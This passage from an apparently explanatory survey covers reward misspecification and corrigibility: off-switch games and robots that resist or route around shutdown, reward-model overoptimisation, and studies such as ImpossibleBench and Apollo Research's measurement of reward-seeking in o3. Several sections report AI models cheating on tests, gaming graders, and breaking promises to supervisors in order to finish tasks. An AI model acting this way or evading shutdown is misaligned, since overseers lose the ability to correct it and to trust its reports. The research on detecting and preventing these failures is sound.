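|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average is 1.75. So the best plan is sometimes to act without asking the human, even one who is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait.

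### Fully updated deference

An AI system can learn what the human knows. The article *updated deference* presents this as an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. Besides acting, waiting or switching itself off, a capable system could avoid being switched off, learn about U by other means, and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their paper on the off switch.

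In the example with values of 10 and −10, this option is worth 6 if learning is free and harmless, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. A system that expects to learn U later can therefore have a reason to protect itself from the off switch while it is still uncertain.

Uncertainty that the system can never resolve does not help, because once the system expects no more useful evidence, it maximises the average over the remaining possibilities, as Demski said of an agent that has finished asking questions. If its designers made it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about U, it would have no reason to respect a human pressing the off switch, since that is also human behaviour.

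If the system's model of people is right, learning first and acting later does no harm, and the person in the example gets 6 instead of 5. The danger comes from a wrong model. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it concludes that they want one of the other two. It then learns that their favourite colour is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. People cannot teach it that they want something else, because its prior gave every other possibility a probability of zero.

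### A sign error and a wrong prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how such errors affect shutdown. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's value and can give the robot instructions. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot counts the −50 as +54.

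The faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever it learns from the human. It therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which takes 2.5 off the average. No option is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown instruction does not help, because the robot expects to gain by ignoring it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Program the robot to obey shutdown orders | The average rises to 0.9 |
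| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works | The faulty robot goes around it, and the average is negative again |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Even a working robot shuts down, so the average is 0 |
| Pay the robot what it expected to earn by continuing | Works if avoiding shutdown costs the robot a little, fails if it brings a small benefit |

The off-switch theorems do not cover these cases because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failures as the reversed sign.

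A robot might try to detect its own errors. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little when its model omits some of what people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant extra features. The paper proposes that the robot follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicts those orders badly. In Carey's counterexample, a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, and after the trial it always does the bad one. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The robot would also have to lack any incentive to remove the module.

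### Whether the model could stay wrong

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch and inverse reward design papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior ruled out everything else. Yudkowsky replied that the AI need not be certain, because it stops deferring once more evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would by then have settled far from human values.

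Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, an uncertain AI has a reason to ask first. But this reason also depends on the AI's model of what counts as harm, so the paperclip maker would ask only about harms that affect paperclips or staples.

Russell also replied that a slightly wrong goal may be good enough. If pursuing it gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the AI. This is right if "slightly wrong" refers to the results. But if the goal's formula is slightly wrong, for example because it omits a single attribute, the theorems on incomplete proxies show that the loss can be unlimited. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

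According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models of human behaviour used to infer rewards are wrong in most applications. This can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although better models reduce them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. For example, someone who always takes the long way home may enjoy the walk or may not know the shortcut, and watching them for longer would not show which.

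### Larger systems

The off-switch game and inverse reward design are both assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows at first. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell called these games mainly a tool for analysis and said that existing methods could not track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made the method work on a much larger problem. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses one neural network to predict both the person's next actions and the rewards of its own, and searches ahead using these predictions. They compared it with PPO, a standard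 reinforcement learning algorithm, on unseen houses with a simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO mostly learned to build very little, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the rest of that row.

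This shows that an assistant can act well under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. It does not test the objection about wrong priors, because the training and test houses came from the same collection. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human and the robot both know the probability distribution that the goal comes from.

Other researchers have applied parts of the idea to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the reward that could explain a model's answers, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit the answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score for an answer with a distribution, and lowers the reward when the score is uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of rewards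 that correlate well enough with the true one, much as the robot in Lavaland planned against a sample of possible weights.

For a language model, unfamiliar answers can play the same role as lava. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how reward models that perform similarly on their training data can score answers very differently once the language model has moved away from that data. This disagreement is a useful warning, and combining the scores cautiously can substantially reduce the harm from optimising them. But reward models trained from different random starting points can still make the same errors, and if all of them overrate the same bad answer, even the lowest score will be too high.

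## Learned reward models and when to stop optimising them

The reward models that score a language model's answers learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict many such choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

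1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and 2.13 if it was 12%. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

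The developer then optimises a language model against the finished reward model. The usual objective, set out in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), is the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ therefore means more optimisation pressure. Best-of-n selection is an alternative that needs no further training.

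The proxy V is the reward model's score, and the true objective U is how good the answer actually is. The developer learns something about how V relates to U from people's comparisons of answers, but mainly for answers like the ones they compared.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how U, the true objective, changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people and treated its score as U. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of its judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

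The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so heavy optimisation against them lowered the gold score less.

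Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and α reflects this. But if normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would never fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

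### Stopping at the peak

A developer who knows α and β can calculate when to stop optimising. The best-of-n curve has the same shape as the school's v − kv², with d in place of the marks. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10.

A mistake about β does the same kind of damage as a mistake about k, but small errors in d matter much less. With β = 0.1, stopping at d = 4 or d = 6 still gives 2.4.

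For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. A stopping point for one method does not work for the other, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

The values of α and β here only illustrate the algebra. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to reach d = 5, and the largest search in the experiment used 60,000 draws and reached d = 3.2.

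Developers don't see this curve in deployment, because plotting it requires the true value at every level of optimisation. They see the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true value peaks. People could rate answers from many stages of training, but neighbouring stages differ so little that each would need many ratings. A developer could instead use α and β from an earlier experiment. Gao and colleagues found that both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but their relation to the amount of training data was less clear.

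Even a perfect gold curve would not measure the difference between what people rate highly and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of grasping it.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so it did not solve the problem, although the result may depend on the training settings. With heavy-tailed errors, as described earlier, such a penalty can fail completely. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation looks more promising in theory. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 0 to 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the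 formula to break down when the rounds are very short.

### When the developer knows only an angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that requires the developer to know only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, which is much less information than the full curve.

The angle comes from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

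Suppose optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises, as long as its own direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and slide along that face, and from then on the true reward may fall. The proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance after each new face.

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards, and φ the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. If the proxy's vector has length 1, the proxy rises by cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is φ + θ away from the path, so the true reward changes by cos(φ + θ). This is negative once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong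 way round, but its formal statement is correct.)

If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5. On a face at 45° to the proxy's direction, the proxy gains 0.71 per unit of distance and the true reward gains at least 0.26, so the agent continues. On a face at 70°, the proxy gains 0.34 but the true reward could lose as much as 0.17, so the agent stops. If the true reward is actually on the other side of the proxy, only 40° from the path, continuing would have gained 0.77.

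The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. Without early stopping, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. With early stopping, it never fell, but the agent gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. These are large losses to accept to prevent a fall that happens about one time in five, and the researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

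If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. The agent's occupancy measure must also be estimated, which can take substantial resources and give noisy results in large environments.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also try to estimate where the proxy is unreliable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that standard training treats the estimated reward as exact, so it does not shrink the less certain estimates.

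A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how far their scores differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. Ensembles worked better if their members came from different pretraining runs than if they differed only in the final stage of training. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors.

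A formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows how much shared errors matter. If J reward models each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.505σ², which is about what two independent models would achieve. Adding models helps much more when the proxies are unbiased and make independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gold reward then approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the shortfall.

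Disagreement between the models cannot reveal an error that they all share. If an answer's true quality is 3 points lower than the developer thinks, and every model's error is 3 points higher, the scores are the same as if the developer were right, so no analysis of them can reveal the mistake. The developer needs outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer. Random noise in that measure looks just like a shared error, so the paper recommends using two measures whose errors are unrelated.

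Shared errors can also appear during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on school maths problems while several evaluators judged its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

Some methods lower the reward of an uncertain answer, as mentioned earlier. If r stands for the answer's possible scores, the discounted reward in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* is

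−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

λ is again the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models give one answer scores of 0 and 4, and both give a second answer 1.5. With λ = 10, the first answer's discounted reward is 1.8, so it still ranks above the second. With λ = 1, its discounted reward is 0.68, so it ranks below. The discounted reward approaches the average score as λ grows and the lowest score as λ shrinks, so a developer who weakens the KL penalty automatically gets a more cautious reward.

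*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* discounts reward using both disagreement among an ensemble of models and disagreement among annotators. It reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, not language models. The method does not discount an answer that every model and annotator overrates.

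### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers usually choose a proxy that tracks the goal under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy, and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, c, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It says reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. This test is much more lenient than unhackability, which a proxy can fail by misranking a single pair of policies.

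In one simulation, an AI system controls a few cars among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which correlates well with short commutes when people drive normally. But when the system is optimised for average speed, its cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while drivers on the ramps never get anywhere.

Their main theorem limits the damage. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

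true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each state and action, take the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, subtract 1 and square the result. Then average over the base policy's behaviour. (The Rényi divergence of order 2, which appeared earlier as a replacement for KL divergence, is the logarithm of 1 + χ².)

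The proof splits the proxy into c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by c gives the bound.

An example from Gans shows the bound at work. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time, and these are acceptable with probability 0.9 and 0.6. It gives a third answer 2% of the time, and this one is acceptable with probability only 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the third answer has in abundance, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the original model, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, so the reward looks highly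 predictive. The table shows what happens as λ falls:

| λ | Share of third answer | Average reward | True acceptance | Lowest acceptance the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 86.2% | 83.0% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 40.0% | 37.0% |

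Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Strong optimisation favours the third answer, whose reward is only 0.02 higher than the first answer's. A developer who knows c can calculate the last column without knowing the true acceptance after optimisation. The bound is highest when λ is about 0.03, where true acceptance is also almost at its peak.

But the developer has to estimate c from ordinary answers, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing the third answer. If that happens, the correlation between reward and acceptability in the sample is exactly 1, so the penalty term vanishes and the bound appears to allow unlimited optimisation.

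Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that penalises √χ² instead of KL divergence. Like a Rényi penalty, √χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy gives answers that the base policy almost never gives. For agents that take many steps, they also apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, because small changes to individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

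They compared true rewards under different penalties (higher is better):

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

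A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later steps, so penalising its actions is the same as penalising its occupancy measure. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties' results is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The clearest gain is in glucose control. However, each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

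### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues left open how much optimisation a given amount of comparison data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a theorem and a larger experiment. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in gold reward is then at most

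σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so about 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. They give the policy no useful information about any other answer, and the best of N normal draws averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, for example, the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the divergence beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7.

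Their proof that a gain of roughly this size is achievable uses the conditional expectation of the gold reward given the comparisons as the proxy. This proxy is therefore right on average for any policy that uses only those comparisons, and optimising it harder makes the gold reward level off instead of falling. Under these assumptions, if the gold reward falls, the reward model is not that conditional expectation.

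Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99% of its variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80% for √M. For that proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger ones when the labels had no noise.

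This is more useful to developers than a curve that needs gold scores, because they know how many comparisons they have. It shows how the KL limit should grow with the data, but doesn't give its exact value. Nobody has measured p directly, and the researchers found each peak from the gold scores. They used no human labels, and reweighted a fixed sample of answers instead of training a policy.

Since 2022, researchers have also found overoptimisation with other kinds of proxy. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weak.

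Many developers now use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model checks answers against. Rubrics are useful for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting score as the true reward plus noise and a bias, for instance towards long or flattering answers. Optimisation can raise the bias instead of the true reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that fooled the checker by adding long evaluations of their own work. Models can also cheat on programmatic tests.

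*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical task in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Sometimes the true reward hardly rises before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why, using a small model that is simple enough to calculate exactly. It compares two proxies with the same maximum error. If the proxy overrates bad answers that are rare at first, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. If the proxy overrates an answer that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. So a developer can't tell from the maximum error whether any optimisation is safe.

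*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early fall of this kind in a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats, less than a twentieth of what picking the better of two samples would produce, so a limit of several nats would not have prevented the fall. By the end of the run, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. The results on the 84 questions, whose answers were known, were enough to justify stopping after a tenth of the run.

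## Language models that can tell the test from the task

When a program can check an answer, developers don't need a learned reward model. For coding tasks they usually use unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The proxy V is how many tests the code passes, and the true objective U is how well the code meets the written specification. A language model can read both the tests and the specification, so it may detect a mismatch that the designer missed. But as in the school example, an agent that knows how V and U differ may still pursue V.

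### Tests that contradict the specification

Ordinary tests rarely show whether a model is pursuing V or U, because code that follows the specification also passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) therefore altered the tests so that correct code fails. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain integers within a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test expects 3. They told the models to put the specification first, so every pass counts as cheating.

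The tests were altered in two ways. A "one-off" alteration changes a single expected answer. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer for the same input, so no program can pass both without cheating.

The researchers took 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench, both existing benchmarks. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests. For the software repairs, they ran each altered test on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and discarded any that either passed. The models being tested could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

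GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but on only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. On the conflicting software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The average across eight models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Models cheated more often when the original version of the task was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, a model needs time to understand the program even to cheat. Repeated failure also increased cheating slightly. On the conflicting software repairs, the average cheating rate was 38% when models could submit more than once and 33% when they had a single submission.

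Instructions made a large difference. The loosest version told the models to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told them to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification, and not to fit their code to the tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the models end a task by asking for human help.

| Change | Tasks (conflicting) | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
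|---|---|---|---|---|
| From loose to strict instructions | Algorithm problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% | – |
| From looser to strict instructions | Software repairs | 66% to 54% | – | 55% to 50% |
| Strict instructions, plus an option to ask for help | Software repairs | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect |

The high cheating rates under loose instructions are partly a matter of interpretation. Programmers often trust a test more than a vague specification, and a model told to "pass all tests" could reasonably think its user wants exactly that. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the algorithm problems even when the instructions did not mention passing the tests. GPT-5 also cheated on more than half of the conflicting software repairs when told to stop and report the problem, which this interpretation cannot explain. The effect of offering a way out suggests that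 GPT-5 and o3 could often recognise an impossible task but kept trying to pass because the setup gave them no other option.

Strictly worded instructions did not measurably reduce performance on the original algorithm problems. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original software repairs. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and prevented some of the cheating.

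Zhong and colleagues also asked other models to spot the cheating from transcripts. Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% of the cheating on the software repairs. In one case it missed, the cheating model had justified its code as necessary for compatibility with older versions. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

These models date from 2025, but the problem has continued. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and recorded the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model on one of its standard setups.

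### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that passes a faulty test may be pursuing a high score, or may think its user wants the test to pass. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to tell these apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

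If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's intentions behave identically. The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and taught them opposite things about what the grader and the developer prefer. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

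The researchers trained each copy on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which describe a world where these preferences are real. They did this rather than state the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it.

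Teaching a model about the grader alone did not work. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks, it may assume that users like them too and use them for the users' sake. The researchers saw this in early trials, when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Giving the grader and the other party opposite preferences rules this out, because the model cannot please one by doing what the other prefers.

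The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers matched the two parties' documents in number, length and tone. They used three coding choices that have no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control that they expected to matter little to a model writing code.

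To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, and tested whether the method could identify each one. On short programming tasks it always could. For instance, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this is because the original model already leaned that way and the training was too weak to reverse it. If so, the method is working properly, but these results are still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

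### What happened over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies per stage, or 144 in all, to cover every pair of parties, every coding choice and both directions.

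On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with each of the other three parties. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it had read. The researchers also concluded that the rise did not come from later versions absorbing the documents better, or from remembering them more often because they reasoned for longer. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

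They then replaced the coding choices with a choice between honesty and finishing the job. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then has to break the promise to complete its task. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
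|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers mostly report such gaps as differences in log-odds, because differences between percentages shrink near 0 and 100. The odds that the early version breaks the promise are about twice as high when the grader rewards completion, and for the late version they are about 68 times as high.

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly when they said the grader rewards honesty. In that case it usually kept its promise, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

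In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. But it also reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and it broke its promise. The model could state what its developers wanted but did what its grader rewarded, so more information about the developers' wishes would not have helped.

Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one of the coding choices, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. The gap was 15 points in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the specific ways these models cheated, so Højmark and colleagues think the models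 had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The method cannot distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. It may stop working on models that notice that their beliefs were implanted. Training on the documents might also change a model in other ways, and the researchers did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated prompts.

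*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the rise in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The effect might depend on how a developer trains its model. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could be due to a poor setup.

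OpenAI researchers had already found that o3 reasoned more about its graders as the same run went on. That evidence depends on the model's written reasoning, whereas the experiment with implanted beliefs measures its behaviour.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of such training, proposes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when tasks are more varied.

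A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two habits that raise its score. A local trick works in only one type of task and starts with a weight of 1%. Working out what the grader wants helps in every type of task, but starts with a weight of only 0.001%. Each step of training in which a habit is useful multiplies its weight by e^0.01, or about 1.01, and the weight of everything else the model might do stays the same. After 1,000 steps, the habits' shares of the model's behaviour are:

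| Training | Local trick | Working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| One type of task | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Ten types, with 100 steps each | 2.2% | 18% |

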